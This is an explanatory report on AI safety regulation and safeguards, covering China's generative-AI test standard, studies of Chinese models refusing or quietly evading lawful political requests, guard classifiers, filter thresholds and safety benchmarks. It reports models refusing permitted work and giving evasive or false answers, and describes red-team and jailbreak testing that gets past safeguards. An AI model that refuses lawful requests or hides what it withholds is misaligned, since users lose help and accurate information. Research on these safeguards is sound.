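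A larger sample would fix most of this. With 3,000 questions, a score of 95 per cent would mean a true rate between about 94 and 96 per cent, and a model with a true rate of 93 per cent would practically never pass. The required 300 questions are a minimum, so a regulator could ask for more. Assessing 3,000 answers by hand takes ten times as long, but that is a modest amount of work for a service with millions of users.

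A larger sample can't correct a bad question bank. The calculation treats the 300 questions as a random draw from all the questions of that kind users might ask, but they come from a list that someone wrote. If the list consists of crude requests that any model would refuse, a high score is little evidence of how the model handles subtler ones.

### One hundred risky answers in a thousand

The qualified rate is based on a larger sample, so luck affects it less. A model whose true rate is 88 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent on 1,000 questions. But the 90 per cent threshold is hard to interpret, since it allows 100 risky answers in every 1,000.

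The test questions are meant to provoke risky answers, whereas most people ask a chatbot for recipes or help with an email. Suppose a service answers 10 million prompts a day and one prompt in 1,000 resembles those in the bank. A model at the pass mark would produce 1,000 risky answers a day to those prompts before filtering, or 0.01 per cent of its output. If the share were one in ten, it would produce 100,000. The standard does not require providers to measure this share, so nobody can convert a qualified rate into a rate for ordinary traffic.

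Averaging over 31 risks can also hide a model's failure on any one of them. The bank must contain at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the others. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 20 on defamation, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that defamed someone in all ten answers would lose only one percentage point and could still pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would catch such a failure, but would need far more questions per risk to be reliable.

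### Which political requests do Chinese models refuse?

Outside researchers Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions of their own about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They generally put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, compared with 0 to 2.8 per cent for the five American models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain it.

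These models date from 2023 and early 2025, before the standard took effect, so the figures cannot show what the standard changed. Newer models still refuse many political requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, with lawful and peaceful requests, such as for help organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in a fictional place. General caution cannot explain this difference, because the task stayed the same.

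American models also refused more often when the request concerned China (23 per cent, against none for the foreign democracy), so the pattern is not unique to Chinese developers. Liu and colleagues also found no firm evidence that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics. They compared how often models refused harmful political requests and equally harmful non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests, but 24 per cent of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups produced a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when they excluded the two most permissive American models.

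The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 per cent of requests merely to express a political opinion. They still refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which focused on posts that could bring people together and often allowed criticism.

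But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time in a separate test. Developers may block too much because they expect worse consequences for themselves if they miss a harmful request than if they block a harmless one. Training against other kinds of harm may also have made the models refuse political requests. The experiment could not distinguish between these causes.

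The models might still pass the official test despite refusal rates of 42 and 86 per cent, because the standard's 5 per cent limit applies only to questions in the must-answer bank. The bank has to cover China's political system, but its author does not have to include requests for petitions or complaints about policy, so a model could refuse all such requests and still pass.

### True statements and missing answers

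Some of the content that Chinese models withhold is true. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 factually grounded statements critical of China. One critical statement was that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows the share of requests for which the model promoted the statement without weakening it.

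| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 also comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai. Its result shows that a Chinese model doesn't have to behave this way, which is a reason not to treat "Chinese models" as a single category.

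Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for less visible gaps in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In early 2025, they asked it to comment on 646 topics, nearly all in Chinese, from an archive of material censored in China. Only 12 topics (1.9 per cent) produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72 (11 per cent), the topic's key terms appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the final answer.

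This method is crude because an answer can discuss a topic in other words. The comparison group was also small. None of its 20 non-sensitive topics produced such a gap, but that would happen about one time in ten even if the true rate were the same 11 per cent. The result is more convincing alongside the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. The Chinese standard does not define a refusal, so a tester could count only open refusals and record these evasive replies as answers, which would make the model look more helpful than it is.

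Models may also give false answers. Pan and Xu rated about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models they assessed. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Such errors can come from gaps in the training data as well as from deliberate restrictions. Whatever the cause, the test for political content gives the provider little reason to correct them.

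Official positions also appear in answers. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. An American agency has an interest in how Chinese competitors look, but that does not explain why the same model's results differ between languages. The effect can extend to questions about other countries. In *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

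### Where do the restrictions come from?

Some restrictions are built into the model, while others are applied by the service that runs it. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 refused questions about Chinese politics, or gave stock positive answers, even when users ran it on their own computers. A filter on the company's servers could not have caused this, so the restriction must be in the weights, and anyone who builds a product on the model inherits it unless they remove it. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, also filters at the service level. In the tests by Quelle and colleagues, its servers blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about facts critical of China.

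A rule that tests raw model output favours changing the model itself, because nothing else can raise the score. Such changes may protect people who download the model against content that is harmful everywhere, but they also carry Chinese political restrictions to users in countries where the restricted content is lawful.

It is harder to prove that the regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate in the study by Pan and Xu, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation making later models stricter, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate, and one early model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Decades of censorship have also removed material from the Chinese internet, so models trained on it may know less. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. Refusals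 fell, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models, so the language of the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Models from outside China show why a refusal is weak evidence of state censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared models' answers about political figures and found very high refusal rates for two Russian models when prompted in Russian. But Google's Gemini also refused often because of its safety filters, and some apparent refusals occurred because the model lacked information about the person. The experiment with swapped city names avoids much of this ambiguity, but it also cannot show why a developer built the model that way.

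### The Chinese case for testing first

The Chinese authorities present the standard as a safety baseline. According to its introduction, generative AI has brought convenience and many new risks, and these risks make common requirements urgent. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the same group that must file with the CAC.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), legal scholars at Renmin University in Beijing, describe China's approach in *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* as a "middle path" between American reliance on industry and the EU's comprehensive legislation. They argue that removing content after the fact, which the older platform rules rely on, is not enough for a generative model, because its inner workings are hard to inspect and it can produce large amounts of illegal content before anyone complains.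 In their view, providers therefore need duties that apply while they build and run the system.

This is a good argument for testing before release, and the EU's ban on inadequately protected image generators rests on similar reasoning. The must-answer bank also discourages at least some excessive blocking. But the argument applies to any list of forbidden content, so it does not justify treating harm to the national image as a safety risk alongside the promotion of terrorism, or refusing to help someone write a lawful petition.

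### What is known about enforcement

According to CAC figures that Pan and Xu cite, 238 generative AI services completed the filing process in 2024. They also cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which reported that specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing on their answers to politically sensitive questions. The CAC may therefore check an applicant's own favourable test results.

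The CAC also acts after launch. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. In its public report, it credited BaiChuan with abandoning questionable data sources, and companies including 360 with improving their systems for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Users can see the effects on Baidu's Ernie Bot, where Pan and Xu found that some prompts ended the conversation and erased it from the user's history.

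These accounts describe filings, audits and corrections, but not how many services failed the test, what the others scored or any penalty for missing a pass mark. They also cover the period before the standard took effect. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter requirements, because competition in China is fierce and new models are released rapidly. Every important update requires another safety assessment, which the provider carries out itself.

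## How do safeguards stop an output?

A large chatbot service usually combines several safeguards, which act at different times and fail in different ways. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour, Anna Berg, and types: "Write a post saying that Anna stole from the school fund, and add handcuffs to her picture." Anna stole nothing, so the post would probably defame her. The provider had its first chance to prevent this months before the request, when it assembled the training data.

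### Cleaning the training data

The European Union regulation lists data cleaning first among possible measures. Before training, software compares each document or picture with lists of known illegal files, runs a classifier over the rest and discards whatever scores above a threshold. This works best for specialised content. A language model cannot repeat instructions for making a nerve agent if it never processed them, and an image model trained without nudity usually draws naked bodies badly.

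Cleaning the training data cannot help Anna, because accusations, names and pictures of handcuffs are ordinary material, and a model can combine things it learned separately. For the same reason, an image model may still be able to produce abuse images even if the provider deletes every one from the training data. Cleaning can also remove useful material, such as medical photographs, and mistakes are expensive to correct because the provider may have to train the model again.

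### Training a model to refuse

After learning from the cleaned data, a model will continue almost any text, including a harmful request. Developers then train it to decline some requests, using example replies and preference ratings. Training on prompts paired with good replies makes those replies more likely. To produce the ratings, people or another model compare several replies to the same prompt. A separate program learns to predict the ratings, and developers use its predictions as a reward in further training, which makes highly rated replies more likely.

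The choice of reward matters a great deal. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small chatbot in two ways with Qwen3Guard, a guard model, which is a language model retrained to classify prompts and outputs. In the first, an answer earned one point if Qwen3Guard rated it safe and nothing otherwise. In the second, the reward was a helpfulness score, capped at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe answer. The team then tested the chatbot on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts and had two other models judge its answers.

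| Training | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to a larger Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Reward for safety only | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Reward for safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Training with the first reward made the chatbot refuse nearly everything, because a refusal is always safe. Training with the second reward made its answers much safer with fewer refusals than before, though the two judges' ratings differ on how much safer.

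A model with good refusal training may decline to accuse Anna because the request resembles others it learned to decline. But it cannot check what she did, and the same statement about a convicted thief could be lawful news. The model also generates refusals by sampling tokens, as it does any other output, so it may refuse in one run and comply in the next.

### Word lists and image fingerprints

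When a request reaches the service, the checks that need the least computing can run first. A keyword filter, which needs far less computing than a model, searches the text for each entry on a list and blocks the request or marks it for closer inspection if it finds one. Because the filter ignores context, the entry "bomb" stops a question about Hiroshima, and the request about Anna gets through because it contains no word that a list could sensibly ban. The 10,000-entry library in the Chinese standard has the same weakness. Lists work better for text that is rarely innocent, such as the web address of a known abuse site.

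The service can check the uploaded photograph by hash matching, which compares its fingerprint with those of known images. Ofcom proposed this method for platforms. A simple way to compute a fingerprint is to shrink the picture to eight rows of nine grey squares and record, for each pair of neighbours in a row, which square is brighter. This gives a string of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing or compressing the picture changes few of them, whereas the strings of two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 places on average. The software reports a match if two strings differ in only a few places, say five or fewer.

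Providers can use fingerprints to check uploads and clean training data, but not to recognise new outputs. A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on the list, so a classifier that examines the content has to catch it the first time it appears.

### How a classifier turns text into a score

Next, a classifier can examine the prompt before the model answers it. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model with 3 billion parameters. The model takes an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or picture to check.

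The model does not write out a reply. Instead, the software takes the raw scores that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

*score* = exp(*yes*) / (exp(*yes*) + exp(*no*))

If the raw scores are 1.2 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", the final score is 0.69. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so it would report a violation. The final score can be read as a 69 per cent probability only if about 69 of every 100 texts with this score break the rule, which engineers have to check on labelled examples.

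In Anna's case, the provider might use a classifier to score how likely the prompt is to request a damaging claim about a private person. The score would probably be high, but it would be just as high if the accusation were true, because the classifier's input contains no evidence about the theft.

Prompts are also harder to judge than responses because an alarming prompt can get a harmless response. The Qwen Team found that public test sets and guard models differ more in how they classify prompts than in how they classify responses. The team suspects that some developers want to stop risky prompts at once, while others let them through and expect the model to respond safely.

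### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are forbidden. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Forbidden prompts missed | Permitted prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 600 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops eight more forbidden prompts and blocks 500 more permitted ones. Many people would accept that exchange for child abuse images but not for rude jokes, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category.

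*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype filter that Anthropic built to stop its chatbot Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers made the prototype so strict that it would have refused about 44 per cent of all Claude traffic. For a later version, they tried many combinations of thresholds for prompts and outputs and kept the one that caught the most harmful requests while false blocks stayed within set limits, such as 5 per cent of single questions from a public collection of chats.

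The improved method refused only about 1.7 per cent of traffic under the prototype's rules and let fewer harmful answers through. Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced both errors. The researchers also added many more descriptions of permitted content and more varied training examples, which helped the classifier distinguish it from harmful content.

Qwen3Guard leaves part of this choice to the operator by labelling content as safe, controversial or unsafe. To find controversial examples, the Qwen Team trained a stricter and a more permissive model and collected the cases on which the two disagreed. The operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Strict mode agreed more closely with the human labels in some public test sets, and loose mode did in others.

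### Fixed categories or a written policy

Engineers build a traditional classifier by labeling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the policy is never part of the classifier's input. The classifier infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If a legislator changes a definition, the engineers have to revise the labels and retrain the classifier.

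Other guard models take a written policy as input together with the content, so the operator can change the rule by editing the text. Current open models include both kinds:

| Guard model | Developer | Parameters | Rule it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Fixed categories | Label |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Up to 8 billion | Fixed categories | One of three labels, and a category |
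| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | Written policy | Reasoning and label |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Nvidia | 4 billion | Standard categories or written policy | Label, with reasoning if wanted |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Written question | Score |

The two designs are converging. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with standard categories that also accepts an operator's own policy. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model with more than 80 built-in risk types, which an operator can narrow, expand or replace.

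A written policy suits a law such as the EU ban on intimate images, because the operator can include the law's exceptions for cartoons and covered bodies. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy, and that this reasoning takes more time and computing. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select which content to examine more closely. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of all computing in some of its recent launches.

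Applying several policies at once is also difficult. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave the right result under every policy for only 46 per cent of the test items. A single error makes the whole item count as wrong, so accuracy on each policy can be much higher than this. For example, a classifier with 93 per cent accuracy on each of ten policies and independent errors would get 48 per cent of items completely right.

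Giving a policy to a guard model trained on fixed categories helps only a little. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4 caught 42 per cent of the harmful posts with its own categories and 50 per cent with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model that Meta built it from caught 83 per cent with the same policy and flagged fewer posts overall. Shieldstral, designed for changing policies, caught 96 per cent but flagged a third of all posts. The percentages are rough because fewer than 30 of the posts were harmful, and guard models are mainly meant for conversations with chatbots. Still, a provider would be unwise to assume that a guard model can apply any legal definition it is given.

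Neither design supplies missing facts, such as whether a copyright owner gave the explicit permission that Qwen3Guard's copyright category depends on.

### Standing instructions

If the request passes these checks, the software places the provider's standing instructions before the user's prompt and gives the combined text to the model. These instructions, also called a system prompt, might tell the model not to accuse private individuals of crimes. The provider can change them within minutes, without retraining the model.

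Instructions are also fairly weak, because they are just more text that affects the probability of each next token. OpenAI tested this by telling models never to write a certain phrase, then trying to get them to write it through user messages. The larger of its two general-purpose open models followed the instruction in 91 per cent of cases and the smaller in 79 per cent. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a provider cannot rely on an instruction alone to prevent an output, especially for material that must never appear.

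### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display text as the model produces it, so a filter that waits for the complete answer acts too late. Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that estimates, at every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The software stops the text when this score crosses a threshold. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a similar system, StreamGuard, which calculates a risk score for the unfinished answer at each token.

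A filter that checks every token has more chances to raise a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if such a filter triggers at any point. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, the filter would stop about 1 per cent of harmless 1,000-token answers. Qwen3Guard therefore acts only when it flags two tokens in a row.

A user may also read part of a harmful sentence before the filter raises an alarm. In 813 answers where human annotators had marked the first harmful sentence, Qwen3Guard's first alarm fell within that sentence about 86 per cent of the time. A provider can avoid this by holding back the text until the filter has checked it, but users then wait longer. Stopping an output also depends on the surrounding software. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier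 had raised an alarm.

An answer that looks harmless on its own, such as "Use twice as much and leave it overnight", could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for a poison. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced Anthropic's separate prompt and output classifiers with one that examines the answer together with the prompt. Testers then found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate per attempt, but the checks needed 50 per cent more computing.

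In Anna's case, the output classifier has an advantage over the prompt classifier, since it can examine the actual accusation and the edited picture.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

The 2025 version that Anthropic considered practical covered chemical weapons. It increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7 per cent. It also raised refusals by 19 in a random sample of 5,000 conversations (0.38 percentage points).

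The 2026 version saves computing by checking in two stages. The first stage, a linear probe, reuses internal numbers that Claude already calculates for each token as it writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the score is high, a stronger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores.

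In a month-long trial on Claude traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system marked 0.05 per cent of all exchanges for refusal. At that rate, a service with 10 million prompts a day would still refuse 5,000 of them, some justifiably. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system requires roughly 1 per cent more computing.

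When Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs directly, the new one reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.05 per cent of traffic. Anthropic describes an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but those figures come from different trials. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.036 and 0.038 per cent, but they needed much more computing, and testers found weaknesses in them more often.

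The low compute use also depends on the subject. Few people ask about nerve agents, so a first stage that uses little compute can clear almost all traffic without further checks. A defamation filter would have to examine every answer that makes a claim about a person or a company, which is a much larger share of traffic.

### Accounts and complaints

Filters check one exchange at a time, while abuse detection looks for patterns across a user's requests. If a filter misses 5 per cent of forbidden requests and its errors are independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the service suspends the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Providers can also limit the number of requests or reserve risky features for verified adults.

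These limits are less effective when a suspended user can open another account. They can also restrict innocent users, such as a journalist researching online abuse. To look for patterns, the provider must keep and analyse conversations, which data protection law restricts. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety checks in the background and intervenes after the answer has gone out, which keeps the service fast but does not stop the first harmful answer.

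If every safeguard fails, Anna may find the post in a neighbourhood group. She may never have used the chatbot, so the provider needs a complaint form open to everyone. The provider cannot delete the post from another company's site, but it can try to reproduce the output and prevent similar ones. The quickest fix is to block her name, but this also stops accurate statements about her and everyone else called Anna Berg. A better fix is to add the case to the classifier's written policy or training examples, then rerun earlier tests to check for new errors.

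Users also complain about false blocks, and some classifiers give staff little information for reviewing those complaints. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma returns only the probability that content violates a written policy, with no reasons. A model that writes out its reasoning is more helpful, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so staff have to check the decision against the policy itself.

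### Why a second filter may add little

Suppose two filters check every output, either can block it, and each misses 5 per cent of forbidden outputs. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25 per cent of forbidden outputs (0.05 × 0.05). If they miss exactly the same outputs, the combined miss rate stays at 5 per cent. In general, the combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the second filter also misses.

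| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Combined miss rate | Let through, of 10,000 forbidden outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.25% | 25 |
| 20% | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 100% (same errors) | 5% | 500 |

Some users keep finding new ways around safeguards, so Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to try to get past theirs. On a sample of the resulting prompts, a model with refusal training alone gave harmful answers 14 per cent of the time. Adding a prompt classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The output classifier was clearly worth having, but it still let through about a quarter of the harmful answers that remained after the prompt classifier.

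Filters often share errors because developers build them from similar models and train them on the same examples. If a provider used Qwen3Guard both to reward refusals during training and to filter the finished chatbot's answers, a harmful answer that Qwen3Guard mistook for safe would pass both times. The Qwen Team avoided a similar problem in its experiment by using other models to judge the results.

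Filters can complement each other better when they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less closely related than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more harmful answers than combining the two classifiers, and it used less computation.

Extra filters can also add false blocks. If each of two filters wrongly blocks 1 per cent of permitted outputs and either can block alone, together they wrongly block between 1 and 2 per cent. A two-stage system reduces this problem because the first stage only selects outputs for the second to check. But the second stage never checks a forbidden output that the first has missed, so engineers have to set the first stage's threshold for selecting outputs low.

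### What remains when the weights are public

So far, this section has described systems that the provider fully controls. If the provider publishes the model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers without most of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|
| Cleaned training data | Its effect remains unless someone trains the model on the missing material |
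| Refusal training | Its effect remains at first, but further training can remove it |
| Standing instructions | The new operator writes them |
| Keyword lists, fingerprints and classifiers | They work only if the new operator installs them |
| Account limits and abuse detection | They exist only if the new operator runs a service with accounts |
| Complaints and correction | The original provider can publish a better version but cannot change existing copies |

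A company that downloads a model for its own customer service can rebuild most of this protection, partly with the open guard models described above, but someone who wants forbidden material has no reason to do so. The provider therefore has to do as much as it can before publication, through data cleaning and refusal training, and test for uses it did not intend. OpenAI advises against using its gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, but it tested how they answer harmful requests because anyone who downloads them can use them that way.

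## How can anyone tell whether a filter works?

A provider that has to show a regulator that its filter works usually tests it on content that engineers have already classified and counts the errors. These counts are easy to misread, because a filter that makes almost no errors in a test can still be wrong about most of what it blocks in everyday use.

### Recall, false blocks and precision

Engineers describe a filter with several rates, each of which divides by a different total:

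- Recall is the share of forbidden outputs that the filter blocks.
- The false-block rate is the share of permitted outputs that it blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked outputs that really are forbidden.

Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are unlawful. Its filter has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-block rate of 1 per cent.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
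|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Lawful | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 10,940, or 8.7 per cent, so more than nine out of ten blocked outputs were lawful. The filter wrongly blocks only 1 per cent of lawful outputs, but there are 999 lawful outputs for every unlawful one, so these errors far outnumber the unlawful outputs it blocks, even though it catches 95 per cent of them.

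Statisticians call the share of unlawful outputs in the total the base rate. The same filter has a very different precision at different base rates:

| Unlawful share of all outputs | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Many public test sets resemble the first row because they contain similar numbers of forbidden and permitted examples. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise 99 per cent precision for a filter whose blocks are mostly mistakes. Developers of guard models often report F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. F1 has the same problem, falling in this example from 0.97 on a balanced test set to 0.16 on the service's own traffic.

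Overall accuracy is even less useful. The filter classifies 99 per cent of the million outputs correctly, but a service with no filter would score 99.9 per cent.

Low precision matters less if blocked outputs go to a second check, since reviewing 10,940 outputs is much less work than reviewing a million. But if the user gets no answer, the service has withheld 9,990 lawful outputs to stop 950 unlawful ones.

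On live traffic, precision is fairly easy to measure, since staff can review a few hundred blocked outputs. Recall is much harder to measure because the misses are mixed in with everything the filter let through. In the example, a reviewer sampling those outputs at random would have to read about 20,000 to find each miss. Reviewers can find misses faster by reading more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold, but they won't find the ones that the classifier mistook for completely harmless.

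### Proving that a failure is rare

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If each output has the same probability *p* of being forbidden and the outputs are independent, the chance of finding no forbidden output in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

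(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small failure rates, statisticians use the rule of three: if a filter passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires about 475,000 tests. Even with a failure rate limit of one in 100,000, a service with 10 million outputs a day could still produce up to 100 forbidden ones daily.

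A large company can easily generate 300,000 answers, but checking them is slow. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 2,500 hours. A model can check them faster but also makes mistakes. If it overlooks half of all forbidden outputs, finding none in *n* answers supports only a looser upper limit of 6/*n* on how often they occur.

The tests must also be independent. Running 3,000 prompts 100 times each gives 300,000 outputs, but if failures depend mostly on the wording of the prompt, the amount of evidence is closer to that of 3,000 independent tests.

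Testers can save effort by concentrating on risky prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is risky and the system never fails on the others. If 3,000 randomly chosen risky prompts produce no failure, testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 among risky prompts, and therefore below one in a million across all traffic. This works only if they know how common risky prompts are and are right that the rest are safe.

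### Choosing prompts and labelling answers

People who build filter tests can take prompts from real conversations, write their own, or have a model generate them. Real conversations best represent actual use, but they are private and contain few forbidden requests. Experts can write difficult prompts, but only as many as they have time for. Models can generate thousands with little effort, but the prompts tend to resemble one another.

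Someone has to decide which answers break the rules, and careful people disagree. Suppose two labellers each mark 100 of 1,000 answers as unsafe. Both mark the same 70, and each marks another 30 that the other considers safe. They give the same label to 94 per cent of all the answers, but agree on only 70 of the 130 that at least one of them marked unsafe. Two people who both label most answers "safe" will often agree even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this chance agreement, is 0.67 here, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

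When labelers disagree about an answer, a test builder can discard it, take a majority vote or ask an expert to decide. Discarding disputed answers makes the filter look better, because they are usually the ones it is more likely to misclassify.

Large tests increasingly use models as judges. The Qwen Team's training experiment showed that two judges can differ widely on the same answers, so the choice of judge can matter as much as a change to the system. Judges may also change their verdict when a tester rewords the question. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, now checks for this in its ranking of models built to make decisions. It gives them 120 questions in several equivalent forms, such as with the options reordered or a yes-or-no question negated, and measures how consistent their probabilities are.

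### AILuminate

The best-known industry test of chatbot safety is AILuminate, from the non-profit association MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation and unqualified medical advice. A tester gives the system one prompt at a time and records the answer. Several specialised models then check each answer against the written guidelines, and people rate a small share of the answers to verify the models' results.

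For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. It grades a system mainly by comparing it with a reference that combines the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

| Grade | Answers that break the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
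| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all answers |

If the reference breaks the guidelines in 2 per cent of its answers, a system that does so in 2.5 per cent is "Good". A company that buys a "Good" system still doesn't know how often it will fail. The grade could also fall without any change to the system, if MLCommons adopted a better reference.

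The top grade has an absolute limit of fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 prompts, but the judges' errors make it hard to measure whether a system meets it. If the judges wrongly reported one harmless answer in 1,000, a system with no real violations would have about 12 reported and narrowly miss the grade. For a single category with 1,000 prompts, even a result with no reported violations would show only that the violation rate is below 0.3 per cent.

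The results of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* apply to users who write in English, are naive or moderately knowledgeable, and have malicious or vulnerable intent. The benchmark does not cover skilled attackers. Its prompts are artificial and, like those in the Chinese test, meant to provoke bad answers, so the results do not estimate how a system performs in ordinary use.

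MLCommons has benchmarked 109 models with its family of tests, according to the latest count in its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use. When testers added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, safety fell for every model tested. MLCommons now has a separate draft benchmark that measures this drop.

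### Measuring unnecessary refusals

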